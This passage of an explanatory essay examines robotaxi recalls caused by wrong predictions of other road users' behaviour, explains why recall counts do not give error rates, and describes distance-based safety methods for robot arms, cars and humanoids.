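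The word "confident" is important because if the robotaxi had considered both outcomes likely, it could have chosen a speed that was safe for either. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), mentions only an "inaccurate prediction" and omits the confidence, which is the more useful half of the diagnosis.

Zoox's next recall was for a different kind of failure, one of detecting a person rather than inferring their intent. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the person. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the risk to software that could stop detecting someone lying right next to a stationary or very slow vehicle.

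Robotaxis can also overreact. In March 2025, NHTSA acknowledged a recall of Zoox vehicles that could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (*ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking*, 2025). NHTSA doesn't attribute the braking to a wrong prediction, but Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent the same kind of needless hard braking, which can itself cause a crash.

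### A speeding driver, a hidden bus and a towed truck

Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, filed two recalls over wrong predictions. The first followed a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022 that injured two people (Shepardson, 2022). A Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the robotaxi predicted that the other car would turn right into its path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on and hit the robotaxi.

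The other car was in a right-turn lane, but its speed suggested that it would not turn. On a turn with a 15-metre radius, for example, a car's tyres lose grip above roughly 25 mph. Turning and going straight are both obvious goals, so the robotaxi's model was probably not missing either one. The robotaxi seems to have relied too heavily on the assumption that drivers obey lane markings, which is an error in its model of how people choose.

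In the second case, on 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out in front of a Cruise car and slowed down, with its rear section blocking the car's view of its front section. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software kept predicting that the bus would move forward, based on how it expected the hidden front section to behave, and the car braked too late and hit the bus. The fault was in the software's representation of the bus, since the visible rear section was already slowing.

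Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, issued a recall after one of its cars hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle in Phoenix in December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crash to a wrong prediction of the truck's motion. The truck's own driver was not controlling that motion, so this case has less to do with intention. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Two human drivers might have made different guesses, but cars running the same software can repeat a mistake until the company changes the software.

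### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a new method for "predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Waymo's software is also designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes identified the car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to let the bus through. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

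As its remedy, Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a sensible fix because a car that obeys the stop arm doesn't need to predict what the bus driver will do next.

But some cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigation was still open when the board published this preliminary account in March 2026.

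*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases. The fix had therefore not ended the problem, but this alone doesn't show that it failed, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the fix.

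Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car could fail to stay stopped because it misread the gesture or because, as with the school buses, another rule outweighed the signal.

Other 2026 recalls are easier to exclude. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) is harder to exclude than Waymo's, because Avride's cars could move into a neighbouring lane "with high confidence" without yielding to the vehicle there, but Avride doesn't say that the software wrongly predicted what the other driver would do.

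### Why recalls do not give a rate

The number of vehicles in a recall is the number that ran the faulty software, not the number of mistakes they made. To calculate how often robotaxis misread people, we would also need to know how many encounters went well, and companies rarely publish that. Cruise did, counting one incident like the 2022 crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Because this rate is based on a single event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 22,000. The count also covers only incidents of that kind, so it is little help in estimating how often other errors occur during left turns.

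Many misreadings leave no record because somebody else compensates for them. A driver who brakes for a robotaxi that is driving badly prevents the crash that would have led to an investigation, much as the Overcooked players stepped aside for their computer partners. Recorded crashes can also be hard to interpret. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Other drivers may have found the test cars hard to predict, but we can't tell without comparable figures for human drivers on the same roads.

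The manufacturer also writes the recall report. Cruise defended its car's decision in 2022, pointing out that the police had put most of the blame on the speeding driver. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that the company filed because NHTSA suggested it, and calls the crash a "singular, exceptional event". Shepardson reported that NHTSA said the software could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path. Both descriptions fit the facts, but only NHTSA treated the prediction as a defect. Even the NTSB relied on data from Uber when it investigated the Tempe crash, and its vehicle automation group included one member from Uber and one from Volvo.

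Recall counts are a poor way to judge which company's robots interpret people best, because a company that readily reports its mistakes would look worse.

### Safety without reading intention

A robot can avoid some of these errors by not relying on intention at all. In a factory, a robot arm can measure how far away a person is and stop before they could reach it, assuming that they might walk straight towards it at any moment. Leaving out margins for sensor error and for the person's reach, the minimum distance is

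S = v_H(t_R + t_S) + v_R·t_R + d_S,

where v_H is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, v_R is the robot's speed, t_R is its reaction time, t_S is the time it needs to stop and d_S is the distance it covers while stopping. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. It has to keep 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres away. A slower arm can work closer to people because it stops sooner. Another approach is to limit the arm's speed and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

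The person steadying themselves on the table would be safe from such an arm, whatever it inferred about the cups. But the arm would also stop for people who were never going to touch it. It still has to detect the person, so the method does not protect against a failure like the one in Zoox's May 2025 recall.

Cars can only partly use this approach. A car at 45 mph takes almost three seconds to stop, even with firm braking, and in that time a person can walk more than four metres. If the car had to assume that everyone within four metres of its lane might step out, it would have to drive very slowly on any busy street, so to travel at 45 mph it has to predict who will cross.

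A car depends less on prediction at lower speeds. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who ran out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and the cause is still under investigation. Once the brakes are on, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph, so a lower speed helps even when a child is hidden and the car has no behaviour to interpret.

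Distance matters for humanoid robots as well. In June 2026, a humanoid kicked a child at a demonstration in China. Nothing published so far shows that the robot misread the child's intentions. A robot performing a programmed kick would hit anyone within reach, and keeping spectators further away would prevent that even if the robot had no model of people.

Stopping is harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power to protect someone nearby can make the heavy machine fall on them. Agility Robotics' humanoid instead lowers itself when a person comes near, so it has less far to fall. Because it responds to the person's presence, it doesn't need to infer whether they are coming to collect a box or just walking past.

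The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 and now includes the rules on distance, speed and contact force that ISO had previously published separately for robots working alongside people. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Neither standard was written mainly for robots that fall over when they lose power. In 2025, a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, was in development for industrial robots that have to balance actively.
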